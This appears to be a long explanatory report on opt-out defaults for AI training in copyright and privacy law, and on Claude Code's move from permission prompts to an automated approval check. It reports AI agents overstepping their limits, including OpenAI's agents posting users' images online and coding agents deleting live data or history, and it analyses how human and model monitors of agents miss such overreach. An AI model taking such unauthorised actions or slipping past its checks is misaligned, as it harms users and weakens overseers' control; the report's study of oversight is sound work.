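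American courts have not settled whether training generative models on copyrighted works is fair use. Two federal judges in California ruled in favour of Anthropic and Meta in June 2025, on different grounds. The judge in the Meta case added that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, because a model's output could flood the market for the works used to train it. In those circumstances, a company would need permission even from owners who never objected.

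In *Field v. Google* (2006), a writer sued Google in a US court for showing stored copies of pages from his website. He knew that the NoArchive tag would have prevented this but chose not to use it. The court treated his silence as an implied licence, one of several grounds on which Google won. An AI company could try a similar argument, but it would be weaker against owners who didn't know they could refuse. The case was also about showing people a stored page, which is very different from training a model on it.

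In December 2025, a federal judge in New York ruled that a refusal in robots.txt does not count as a technical protection under the law against bypassing such protections. The publisher Ziff Davis had argued that OpenAI broke that law by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt. The judge compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass.

| Commercial training in | If the owner says nothing | If the owner refuses |
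| --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | The company may copy | The company needs permission, if the refusal is in a valid form |
| United Kingdom | The company needs permission | The company still needs permission |
| United States | Depends on fair use | Still depends on fair use, but an implied licence is harder to claim |

An opt-out signal can therefore change a company's position under copyright law most in the European Union. Web pages also contain personal data, for which privacy law has separate rules.

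### Is it too late to refuse?

Many website owners learned about AI training only after companies had copied their sites. Under Illyes and Thomson's draft, a preference applies to a page only after the crawler has fetched the updated robots.txt and then fetched that page again. If a company copied a story in 2022 and never returns to it, a refusal added in 2026 does not cover that copy. In its announcement, OpenAI did not promise to remove pages it had already collected.

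The objection is close to decisive for a novelist whose one successful book is in every major dataset. The models have already been trained on the book, and removing its influence would usually mean retraining them without it. Opting out now may not keep the book out of the next model either, if the developer reuses its old data.

A newspaper is in a better position because it publishes new articles every day, and a refusal protects those published after a company starts to honour it. Developers also replace their models often and want recent material for the new ones. A late refusal is still worth making for publishers like this, though it is worth much less than an early one would have been.

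Developers could give late refusals more effect by checking old copies against sites' current preferences before each training run. Anthropic already does something similar with the stored chats of users who opt out. Websites would be harder to check, because pages move, domains change hands and the same text appears in many places. Still, checking a few hundred thousand large sites seems a modest demand when a training run costs millions of dollars.

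One section of Keller and Thomson's draft offers another partial remedy. It would require a developer that distributes a trained model to pass on information about the preferences attached to its training data, so that anyone planning to build on the model would know about them. The section would not help anyone whose preference was unknown at the time, and the working group has not decided whether to keep it.

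Courts could also decide that permission to copy a work does not cover everything a model retains. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI, holding that the exception for text and data mining did not cover its models' memorisation of the lyrics of nine German songs. If higher courts agree, copyright owners whose work a model can reproduce would have a claim whether or not they had opted out. The London court in the Getty case took a different view of what a model contains, so the point remains disputed.

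The timing problem is a good argument for requiring permission first, because a developer that gets permission late can still use the work in its next model. The main difficulty is finding the owners. Millions of pages have no obvious owner, or one who would never answer an email. An opt-in would exclude these pages even though many of their owners wouldn't mind, and it would favor companies rich enough to license large archives. Still, these burdens fall on developers, who can plan for them, whereas mistakes under an opt-out harm owners, many of whom don't know they need to respond.

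## Chats, searches and photos used for AI training unless the user objects

Most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default, as Barrett reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026). Many users never refuse, but when one does, the company can apply the refusal immediately because it stores the chats, trains the models and designs the settings page. A website owner who refuses AI training depends on other companies to read the refusal and follow it.

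### Personal and business accounts

Like OpenAI, Anthropic trains on consumers' chats by default but not on those of business customers.

| Service | Training on personal accounts | Training on business accounts | What a refusal covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | On | Off unless the organisation opts in | New conversations |
| Claude | Already on in the sign-up screen | Off, except for chats sent as feedback | New chats, and stored chats in future training runs |
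| Gemini | On for adults | Separate terms may apply to work and school accounts | Chats held while the setting is off |
| Google Search, Maps and related services | On while history is on | Off for school accounts | Future activity |

Paying for a personal plan does not change the default at OpenAI or Anthropic. The anoni.net community's *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) found no distinction between free and paid plans in Google's help pages either. This apparently surprised some subscribers, as a post about it on the forum Hacker News started a discussion in early November.

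One company may also have several training controls, so a user who turns off one could easily believe they have refused everything. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explained in March 2026 that turning off training in ChatGPT's settings did not affect Sora, OpenAI's video service, which had its own control. A request through OpenAI's privacy portal covered both. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* describes a separate control for voice conversations.

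Businesses get the opposite default partly because many would not sign up without it. A hospital or law firm owes its patients or clients confidentiality, and usually has someone read the contract before staff use the product. It may also buy thousands of accounts, which gives it far more bargaining power than a single subscriber. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* promises these customers that their data stays confidential and belongs to them. The same page lists public internet content, data from partners and material from OpenAI's researchers as training sources for its models, but does not mention consumers' chats.

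European privacy law gives companies another reason. A business that puts its customers' details into a chatbot normally decides how those details are used, and the AI company may use them only on the business's instructions. To train its own models on them, the AI company would need its own legal grounds.

These business defaults also work much like penalty defaults, because an AI company that wants the data may have to offer something in return. OpenAI, for example, has offered some developers free daily usage for sharing their data. Consumers, however, pay the same price whether they leave training on or turn it off.

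Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training* describes an exception to the business default. The company may train on chats from commercial products when someone reports feedback, for example with the thumbs-up button. An employee who only means to praise an answer could therefore share a conversation that the employer had kept out of training.

### Anthropic's pop-up

When Anthropic moved Claude's consumer users from an opt-in to an opt-out for AI training, it began showing existing users a pop-up on 28 August 2025. The pop-up had a switch, already turned on, to allow Anthropic to use their chats and coding sessions to train and improve its models, according to *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*.

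The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* described the consent screen as a dark pattern, a design that manipulates users into a choice. The screen had a large black "Accept" button, a small switch and a faint "Not now" button. "Accept" applied to the new terms as a whole, so a user could press it without noticing that it also settled whether their data would be used for training.

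Anthropic first gave users until 28 September to decide. Its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* records that the company later moved the deadline to 8 October. After that date, users had to choose before they could keep using Claude.

The change applied only to new or resumed chats, so someone who never opened Claude again gave Anthropic nothing new. Someone who pressed "Not now" could postpone the decision until October. The Decoder's statement that anyone who failed to opt out by the deadline would be allowing training was therefore a little misleading. The default affected people who wanted to get back to work and pressed "Accept" without touching the switch. It could also apply to their old conversations, since asking one more question in a 2024 chat about a medical diagnosis counted as resuming it.

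Users who allowed training also let Anthropic keep their data for five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic said the longer period would help it develop models and improve safety. Because one setting controlled both training and retention, users who were willing to help train Claude but didn't want the company to hold their chats until 2030 had to refuse training as well. They could still delete individual conversations to keep them out of future training.

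Refusing had few other drawbacks for users. Claude worked the same way with the training switch off, and users could change the setting later. Anthropic's design did much better at limiting the drawbacks of refusing than at making people notice that they had a choice.

### Google ties search history to training

Google made users give up much more to refuse. In summer 2026 it began moving Search, Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News to a new setting called Search Services History. According to the July version of Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*, Google could use the saved activity to train generative AI models while the setting was on.

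That activity includes what people search for, the places they look at in Maps, the trips they book, the news articles they read, their voice recordings and the pictures they upload to Google Lens, which identifies things in photographs. If two people share a device, one person's history may contain the other's searches. Euronews (2026) reported that Google left its photo storage service, Google Photos, out of the change.

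For most people, training went ahead unless they objected. According to Tom's Guide's *Google wants to train its AI on your search history*, the new setting was on by default except for users who had already turned off an older one, Web & App Activity. Google announced the change by email, but Smalley (2026), in *Google to stop blocking search history*, reported that the subject line did not mention AI and many recipients missed the announcement.

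To refuse, a user had to turn history off, which meant losing the record of new searches, the ability to resume a conversation with Google's AI search, and some personalised results. Google could still use old history unless the user deleted it, so withholding everything also meant erasing years of records. Deletion did not remove everything already collected, because Google disconnects training data from people's accounts and keeps it for up to four years.

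Users could refuse in part by clearing a separate checkbox that let Google save their images, files and recordings, and still keep the rest of their history. But they could not save their searches without also letting Google use them for AI training.

Google did not train generative models on the search history of people with school or university accounts, even when that history was turned on. It could evidently save searches without training on them, but chose not to offer this to everyone else.

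On 30 November, Google's *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026) announced a setting that lets people opt out of training and keep their history. The setting is still an opt-out and applies only to future activity. Google named Search, Maps and Shopping as examples of the services covered, and Smalley found it unclear whether the other four were included. The setting will reach users around the world over the coming months, so in December many still have to give up their history to opt out of training.

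Most users will probably struggle to recognise the new control, since even an editor who follows Google's settings professionally had to guess which one it was. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Lets You Opt Out Of AI Training For Google Search History*, believed it was a checkbox allowing the review of saved media. That could easily be a different permission, because Google's July help page had already promised to ask before showing people's media to outside reviewers.

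Google did not say why it changed course. It had faced months of criticism, and in August a class-action law firm announced that it was investigating the use of search histories without people's affirmative consent. But the search announcement followed a similar one for Gemini on 17 November, so Google may have been redesigning its controls more broadly. The criticism probably influenced the decision, though nobody outside the company can tell how much.

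Before the Gemini change, Google kept chats for 72 hours if users turned off the Keep Activity setting. *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* (McNeal, 2026) reported that Google would now save chats for about two months when history was off. The change benefits users who want a history without training, but it is worse for those who want Google to hold as little as possible. Google noted in May that even the old setting did not stop it from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

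### Meta's image tool and commercial terms

Meta's two disputes of 2026 concerned people who use its services to be seen. In the first, Meta switched on an image tool that drew on public Instagram profiles, then withdrew it after about three days. People with public profiles were exposed to the tool by default. Making a profile private is a poor way to refuse such a tool, because an illustrator or a hairdresser may depend on strangers finding their pictures.

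Three days is also far too short for most of Instagram's users to hear about a new feature, find a setting and change it. Withdrawing the tool protected people who had never heard of it, which an opt-out could not have done, but Meta could not recall pictures that others had already made and saved.

The second dispute was over new commercial terms that Meta published in October for business accounts. The terms let Meta use content from websites connected to those accounts to "provide, develop, improve, research, train" its products. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, described artists and small business owners as livid. If an artist had linked an online shop to Instagram to sell prints, that link could now give Meta permission to use the shop's pictures.

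Meta had planned for the terms to take effect on 30 October. After the backlash, it moved the date to 20 November, removed the word "train" and limited the uses to "advertising and business products". Nieman Lab, which first reported the terms, said legal experts had warned that the new version still gave Meta broad permission.

The experts had good reason to worry about the remaining words. Google's help page on search history lists training generative AI models as an example of how Google will "develop, and improve its services". If Meta interprets those verbs the same way, deleting "train" changes very little. Limiting the uses to advertising and business products probably matters more, although Meta could train a model for those products too.

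A business that ignored the notice and kept its account would fall under the new terms. Refusing was hard for people outside Europe. Cole, whose accounts are American, saw no option to object. The only other way to refuse was presumably to disconnect the website or give up the business account, which was a main source of customers.

In Britain and the EU, Meta offers a form for objecting to its use of personal information for AI. Two Instagram users said they filled it in, gave a reason and received an email approving the objection. When Cole tried to reach the form through a connection that appeared to be in London, Meta's site first offered the option, then displayed an error message that the form was available only in certain regions.

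The form does not help everyone who objects to the commercial terms. European privacy law protects people, not companies, so a limited company can't use it to stop Meta from training AI on its product photographs. A self-employed artist has a better case, because information about a business can count as personal data when it identifies a person.

### Images that OpenAI's agents posted online

All of these companies let users change their minds later, but by then it can be too late. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted links to images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. There were 53 images, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026), and OpenAI did not know about the posts when they happened. Mills reported in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (2026) that the disclosure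 was one of dozens about incidents affecting outside parties.

OpenAI got most of the images taken down, according to Pandey (2026) in *OpenAI Says AI Agents Leaked 53 ChatGPT User Images Online*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that the company also paused training and said its review would take months. OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. The harm is therefore difficult to judge, because a leaked picture of a cartoon dog is a minor embarrassment, while a photograph of a rash or a passport could cause someone problems for years.

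Fifty-three is a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and we can infer little from it about the risk to any one of them. But the incident shows why it matters when a user opts out. OpenAI may use uploaded images and files to improve its models, depending on the user's settings, and turning off the ChatGPT switch affects only new conversations. A user who opted out after reading about the leak could protect photographs uploaded in new conversations, but not one that was already online. Taking down a link also doesn't remove copies that strangers have made.

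Even if the user had opted out in time, the leak might still have happened, because OpenAI also stores uploads so that people can return to their chats, and keeps some content for security or legal reasons. The surest protection would have been not to upload the picture, which for some tasks means not using ChatGPT.

### Consent and legitimate interests

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires a company to have a legal ground for using personal data. Of the six grounds it lists, consent and "legitimate interests" matter most for AI training, and they lead to different defaults.

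Consent requires a clear affirmative act. Silence does not count, and neither does leaving a pre-ticked box alone, as the Planet49 ruling on cookies confirmed. A company that relies on consent therefore needs an opt-in or a forced choice. Consent must also be freely given, which is doubtful when people who refuse lose a feature they want.

A company relying on legitimate interests can start without asking, provided that it passes three tests:

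1. It must have a lawful interest that it can state precisely.
2. It must need the data to pursue that interest, with no less intrusive way of doing so that works as well.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh its own.

People then have a right to object for reasons related to their own situation. The company must stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. In practice this works as an opt-out, although the law requires the company to justify the use before anyone objects.

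A pre-ticked box is not valid consent under European law, and The Decoder argued that Anthropic's preselected switch was therefore illegal. That follows only if Anthropic relied on consent. Wheeler found that the revised privacy policy invoked a legitimate interest in making sure that AI has a positive impact on society. If that is the ground for training, the switch works as a way to object, and Anthropic has to pass the three tests for legitimate interest. An aim as broad as benefiting society makes the first test harder to pass, and a narrower aim such as "making Claude better at coding" would be easier to assess. The pop-up could also break the GDPR's requirement to treat people fairly and openly, whichever ground Anthropic uses.

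Cole makes a similar mistake in writing that the GDPR requires explicit consent for the use of personal data. The GDPR has no such general rule, but it is stricter about sensitive data, such as information about someone's health, religion or sex life. A company can't use this data on the basis of legitimate interests alone. It also needs one of a few exceptions, such as explicit consent. This is awkward for chatbot companies because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. Filters can remove some of this information before training but are unlikely to catch it all.

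In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, accepted legitimate interests as a possible ground for AI training, but said each case must pass the three tests. It suggested that companies could improve their position by offering an unconditional opt-out and leaving time between collecting data and training on it. Two months earlier, the Court of Justice had ruled that a commercial interest can be legitimate, but that the use of the data must be strictly necessary. That case concerned a Dutch tennis association that sold members' details to sponsors.

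Meta paused a plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts in June 2024 after the Irish regulator, which supervises it for the EU, asked it to. It went ahead in May 2025, after making its notices clearer, its objection form easier to use and the notice period longer. A German consumer association asked a court in Cologne to stop the training. The court refused after a preliminary review, finding that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative. It gave weight to users' ability to object or make their posts private.

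The ruling is a limited victory for opt-out training, because it came in urgent proceedings and concerned posts that people had made public. Private chats are a harder case. People's reasonable expectations count under the third test, and someone asking a chatbot about a lump in their neck may not expect to be helping to train it. Regulators' decisions not to intervene are also weaker than approval. When Meta resumed training in Britain in 2024, the regulator expressly said that it had not approved the training.

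A company that starts training before people can object is in a much worse position. In August 2024 the Irish regulator took the social network X to court over its training of the chatbot Grok, complaining in part that X had used many people's posts before offering them a way to refuse. X agreed to stop using public posts it had collected from Europeans between 7 May and 1 August.

The United States has no general federal privacy law with a similar right to object. The Federal Trade Commission warned in 2024 that a company could be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly changed its terms to use people's data for AI. That gives Americans some protection against hidden changes, but little when a company clearly announces that it will use their data unless they object.

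### Would an opt-in leave companies with too little data?

Companies argue that they need real conversations and posts to improve their models. OpenAI says this data helps make its models more accurate and better at solving users' problems. Anthropic expects it to improve its models' coding and reasoning, and to make its safety systems less likely to flag harmless chats. Meta has argued that models need Europeans' posts to understand their languages, humour and local knowledge. Data from volunteers alone, the argument goes, would be scarce and unrepresentative.

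A hypothetical example shows how the two worries differ. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and 20 million of them mostly ask about their health. Under an opt-in rule, 5% of the health group and 15% of the others agree to training. Under an opt-out rule, 10% of the health group and 2% of the others refuse.

| Rule | Health users in the data | Other users in the data | Health users' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
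| Everyone included | 20 million | 80 million | 20% |
| Opt-out | 18 million | 78.4 million | 18.7% |
| Opt-in | 1 million | 12 million | 7.7% |

The opt-in data would contain too few questions about health, so a model trained on it might answer them worse. This skew is a more serious problem than the size of the data, since 13 million people would still supply an enormous number of conversations. Size would matter more for a small company or for a language with few speakers.

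The company could partly correct this by counting each conversation from a health user three times, which brings their share back to 20%. But the correction assumes that the health users who agreed resemble the ones who refused. People with a sprained ankle may agree more readily than people waiting for an HIV test, and weighting can't supply conversations the company doesn't have. The company could pay volunteers to provide the missing conversations.

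The argument from skewed samples has some force, but AI companies' own conduct weakens it. They exclude business customers' data from training, even though it is unusual and valuable and includes much of the professional work their models are supposed to help with. Anthropic also built several successful generations of Claude while its consumer users had to opt in. The change in 2025 suggests that it expected more data to help, not that it needed the data.

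There seems to be no public figure for how many users opt out at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and a low figure would not show what the other users want. In a 2025 survey of Meta users in Germany, commissioned by the privacy group noyb, only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training. Noyb campaigns against Meta's policy, and people often say they care more about privacy than their behaviour suggests, but 7% is still far below the share of users who didn't object.

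A forced choice might give companies more data than an opt-in. In Johnson and Goldstein's organ donation experiment, almost twice as many people agreed when they had to choose as when they had to opt in. But training a company's model is a less appealing cause than donating organs, and most iPhone users refused when Apple made apps ask before tracking them. Anthropic could still have tried a forced choice easily, because it already planned to block people from using Claude until they made a selection. Leaving the switch unset would have added only one click for users.

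## Claude Code's change from asking permission to automatic approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask programmers for permission every few minutes. The agent reads a project's files, edits them and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do anything from listing a folder to erasing a disk. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, from March 2026, called the default permissions "purposefully conservative" because the agent asked for approval before every file write and shell command. If nobody answered the prompt, the agent waited.

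Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most plans have started in auto mode, in which a second AI model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. The agent used to wait until the user approved an action, but now it continues unless the second model blocks the action.

In auto mode the agent can edit files in the project folder without review, because users can later inspect and reverse those edits with version control, which keeps earlier copies of the code. The check covers most other actions. It compares each one with the user's request, and by default it blocks actions such as destroying files that existed before the session, changing a live service or sending sensitive data elsewhere. The agent then looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, the ordinary prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

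### Whom the new default reached

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change a week in advance. The effect on each user depended on the settings that the user or their employer had already chosen.

| Situation | New sessions |
| --- | --- |
| Pro, Max, Ultra or Team user who had never set a starting mode | Auto mode, with a notice |
| User who had personally set another mode | The old mode, though Claude Code might ask once about switching |
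| Team user whose administrator had pinned a mode | The pinned mode, with no question |
| Enterprise, API and cloud platform customers | Prompts at first, then auto mode in later versions |
| Organisations configured for HIPAA, the American health privacy law | Prompts, unless someone chooses otherwise |

Users who liked the permission prompts had no reason to select them in their settings, because prompts were already the default. Anthropic couldn't tell these users from those who had never thought about it, so it moved both groups to automatic approval and showed them a notice. Users who had turned prompts off had recorded a choice in their settings, so Anthropic left it in place and at most asked them to reconsider. Careful reviewers therefore had to act to keep their prompts, while the users with the least protection didn't have to do anything to keep prompts off.

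The new default was stricter than the old one for some users. Many had written standing permissions that let whole classes of commands run without a prompt. Auto mode does not apply the broadest of these permissions, so that the check can review the commands they covered.

Users who know about the change can easily reverse it. A keyboard shortcut returns a session to manual approval, and a line in a settings file makes that permanent. But the terminal notice about the change appears only once, at the top of a session. Users who switch back are also regularly offered auto mode again, because the prompt for a shell command can include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode.

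Anthropic kept auto mode opt-in for its larger customers in August so that administrators could review it, and planned to switch them within about a month. By November, its documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode on every plan and cloud provider for people working in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. Unattended runs still start in manual mode, and any action in them that needs approval fails unless someone approved it in advance.

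On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default the following week in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The figures it had published to support the change covered only Claude Code.

### What people did with the prompts

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to the August announcement. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither figure is proof that people had stopped reading the prompts, because if 97 of every 100 commands were harmless and wanted, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97. Anthropic accepts that most of the prompts were probably for routine commands.

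It therefore compares permission prompts with plans. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies a project and proposes what it will do before it edits anything. Users rejected 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual actions, which suggests that people are willing to refuse when they have something substantial to read. But a plan contains many decisions, so users have more to object to, and the button for refusing one is labelled "No, keep planning". Users press this button whether they want a small correction to a good plan or think the whole idea is wrong.

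The settings data is stronger evidence of fatigue because it records what people did to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one standing permission for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some of these permissions were narrow, such as permission to run a project's tests, but many let the agent run any program written in Python or another language, which in practice allows almost anything. 62% of users had either switched prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off altogether, though a few heavy users could account for many of those.

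Asking first was thus a slippery default. People left it without being urged to, because answering permission requests was tiring, so it protected far fewer of them than its description implied.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an independent study, reached similar findings after examining 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking permission, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining how it would affect the user's files.

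Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Respondents were probably less careful than these figures suggest. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline and shouldn't count as a lasting preference. The same caution applies to Anthropic's settings data. A programmer who switches prompts off after seeing a hundred may have wanted fewer prompts rather than none, but the product didn't offer that option.

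Developers who review code carefully don't always check their agents' actions as carefully. In a survey of 203 developers reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), about half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Code review doesn't catch harmful actions approved this way, because an agent can read a password file or delete data and still produce good code.

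Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who hadn't (43%). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's most striking evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

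People stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the check stopped 800 commands that people had approved, while people stopped 6 that the check allowed. The other two numbers follow by subtraction:

937 − 800 = 137 stopped by both

1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6 = 110 stopped by neither

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
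| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. People caught about 15% of the commands that the check stopped but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that got past the check may have been harder for people too. A person behind the check could still be useful. These testers saw every prompt, and someone who saw only a few doubtful actions might read them properly.

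The study also measured approval fatigue. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed level.

Fatigue can't be the main reason people did so badly, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, when they had seen few prompts. They may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from other tools, failed to understand the commands, or not cared what happened to somebody else's test environment. Part of the steep fall could also come from which testers reached 50 prompts. A tester who clicks through quickly will see more prompts in a session and would probably miss more dangerous commands at any point. Anthropic doesn't say in its account whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point, which would help to separate this effect from fatigue.

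### Does the check beat a careful reviewer?

The gap between 143 and 937 is far too large to be chance, so the check was better than these testers at spotting these commands. To conclude that most programmers are safer in auto mode, we also have to assume that the testers behaved roughly as programmers do at work.

Programmers doing real work might be more or less attentive than the testers. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and a programmer who knows the code may notice, where a stranger would not, that a command touches the wrong folder. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and the commands were meant to be clearly dangerous. Programmers would have to do several times better than 13.6% to approach 89%.

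The experiment also planted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often either reviewer blocks harmless ones. A check that refused everything would have scored 100%. The engineering post reports a separate test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, in which an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. That rate is low enough for the 89% to count as evidence that the check can tell dangerous commands from harmless ones.

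Anthropic commissioned the experiment, built the check and published the result, and no one seems to have replicated it independently. The company also has an interest in agents that stop less often. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories on Anthropic's site, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. None of this makes the numbers wrong, but outsiders should be able to run the same test on their own staff, and it wouldn't be expensive.

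Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that allowed such use of their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but auto mode was still optional then, so its users had chosen it and may have worked on different projects or set up their systems more carefully. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm will be lower there even if the same amount of harm occurs.

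For a careful reviewer, the most useful figure is the check's 17% miss rate on 52 real cases, collected by Anthropic, in which its employees' agents had overreached. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected some of these cases because an employee had refused the action, so an attentive person had already caught them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to tidy up a piece of work, for instance, doesn't authorise erasing its history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites an outside stress test in which automated reviewers also let some overreach through when instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

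The engineering post rightly concludes from this that auto mode is a large improvement for people who had been skipping prompts entirely, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action. This was easy for Anthropic to acknowledge in spring, when only people who wanted auto mode turned it on. The August default also switched careful reviewers to auto mode, unless they had saved their preference.

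Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems customers depend on. Some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed already do. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode when a session touches production systems and checks each command by hand. At Garner Health, Evan Magnussen set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

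This is good advice, but it relies on the user to notice when the work has become riskier. A session can begin with fixing a spelling mistake on a web page and reach the payment system an hour later. The check partly makes up for this by blocking many production changes by default, and a user who knows that a job is dangerous can start it in manual mode.

### Prompts that people can use

Ordinary permission prompts typically show only the next command. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what this leaves out. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so even a fully attentive reader couldn't tell from the prompt that the agent had earlier filled the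 file with raw invoice rows.

They tested four designs on 80 volunteers, 20 for each design. Every participant judged six safe requests and six unsafe ones.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
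| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Adding information cut unsafe approvals from 55% to 32.5%. Showing the exact action accounted for about half of the drop, and adding the instructions and history accounted for the rest. The study was exploratory, and the further drop from arranging the facts around the consequence could be due to chance.

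Volunteers with the worst prompt stopped 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The tasks and people were different, so no single cause explains the gap, but half of the requests in this study were unsafe. People who see unsafe requests that often have a reason to keep checking. Dangerous actions are rare in ordinary work, which makes it hard to stay alert.

Better prompts also take longer to read. At the median times in the table, a hundred prompts a day would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the fullest design. Few programmers would accept that, so a prompt that explains the consequences is practical only if it appears rarely. A clearer display can also give people false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more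 confident, but it didn't meaningfully affect their accuracy.

Showing fewer prompts isn't enough either. Yan had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading bank transactions. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. For another group, a model approved eight actions and referred ten to the person, including all seven that overreached. This group blocked only 53.9% of the overreach.

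Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, since an assistant that phones the airport to confirm a flight is being helpful. But a check that asks the user whenever it finds something suspicious loses much of its value if users approve what it flags. Claude Code's check usually avoids this by blocking the action and leaving the agent to find another way. This protects an inattentive user better, but it also means the user may never hear about a decision they would have wanted to make.

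Yan's third group wrote their own standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The group blocked only about 40% of the agent's overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent was already working, and they then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions it asked about. Participants reported high control under all three arrangements, so their reports are a poor measure of how much control they had.

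### Would fewer, larger decisions keep more control?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval of individual actions as "already showing strain". Its alternatives include reviewing plans before the agent starts and flagging actions that can't be undone. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses two hypothetical safeguards to argue for sending fewer actions to human reviewers. One refers five actions a day to a person and the other refers five hundred. The first reviewer can read all five, but the second is clicking automatically by the three-hundredth harmless request and lets a malicious one through.

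Plan approval is the obvious larger decision. A programmer who reads a plan to replace the login system can object before the agent has changed any files, which is easier than catching the problem through prompts about individual commands. The programmer is like the commander in the Article 36 memo, who keeps control by setting the area and the time limit without picking each target. The 39% rejection rate suggests that many people use the opportunity to object.

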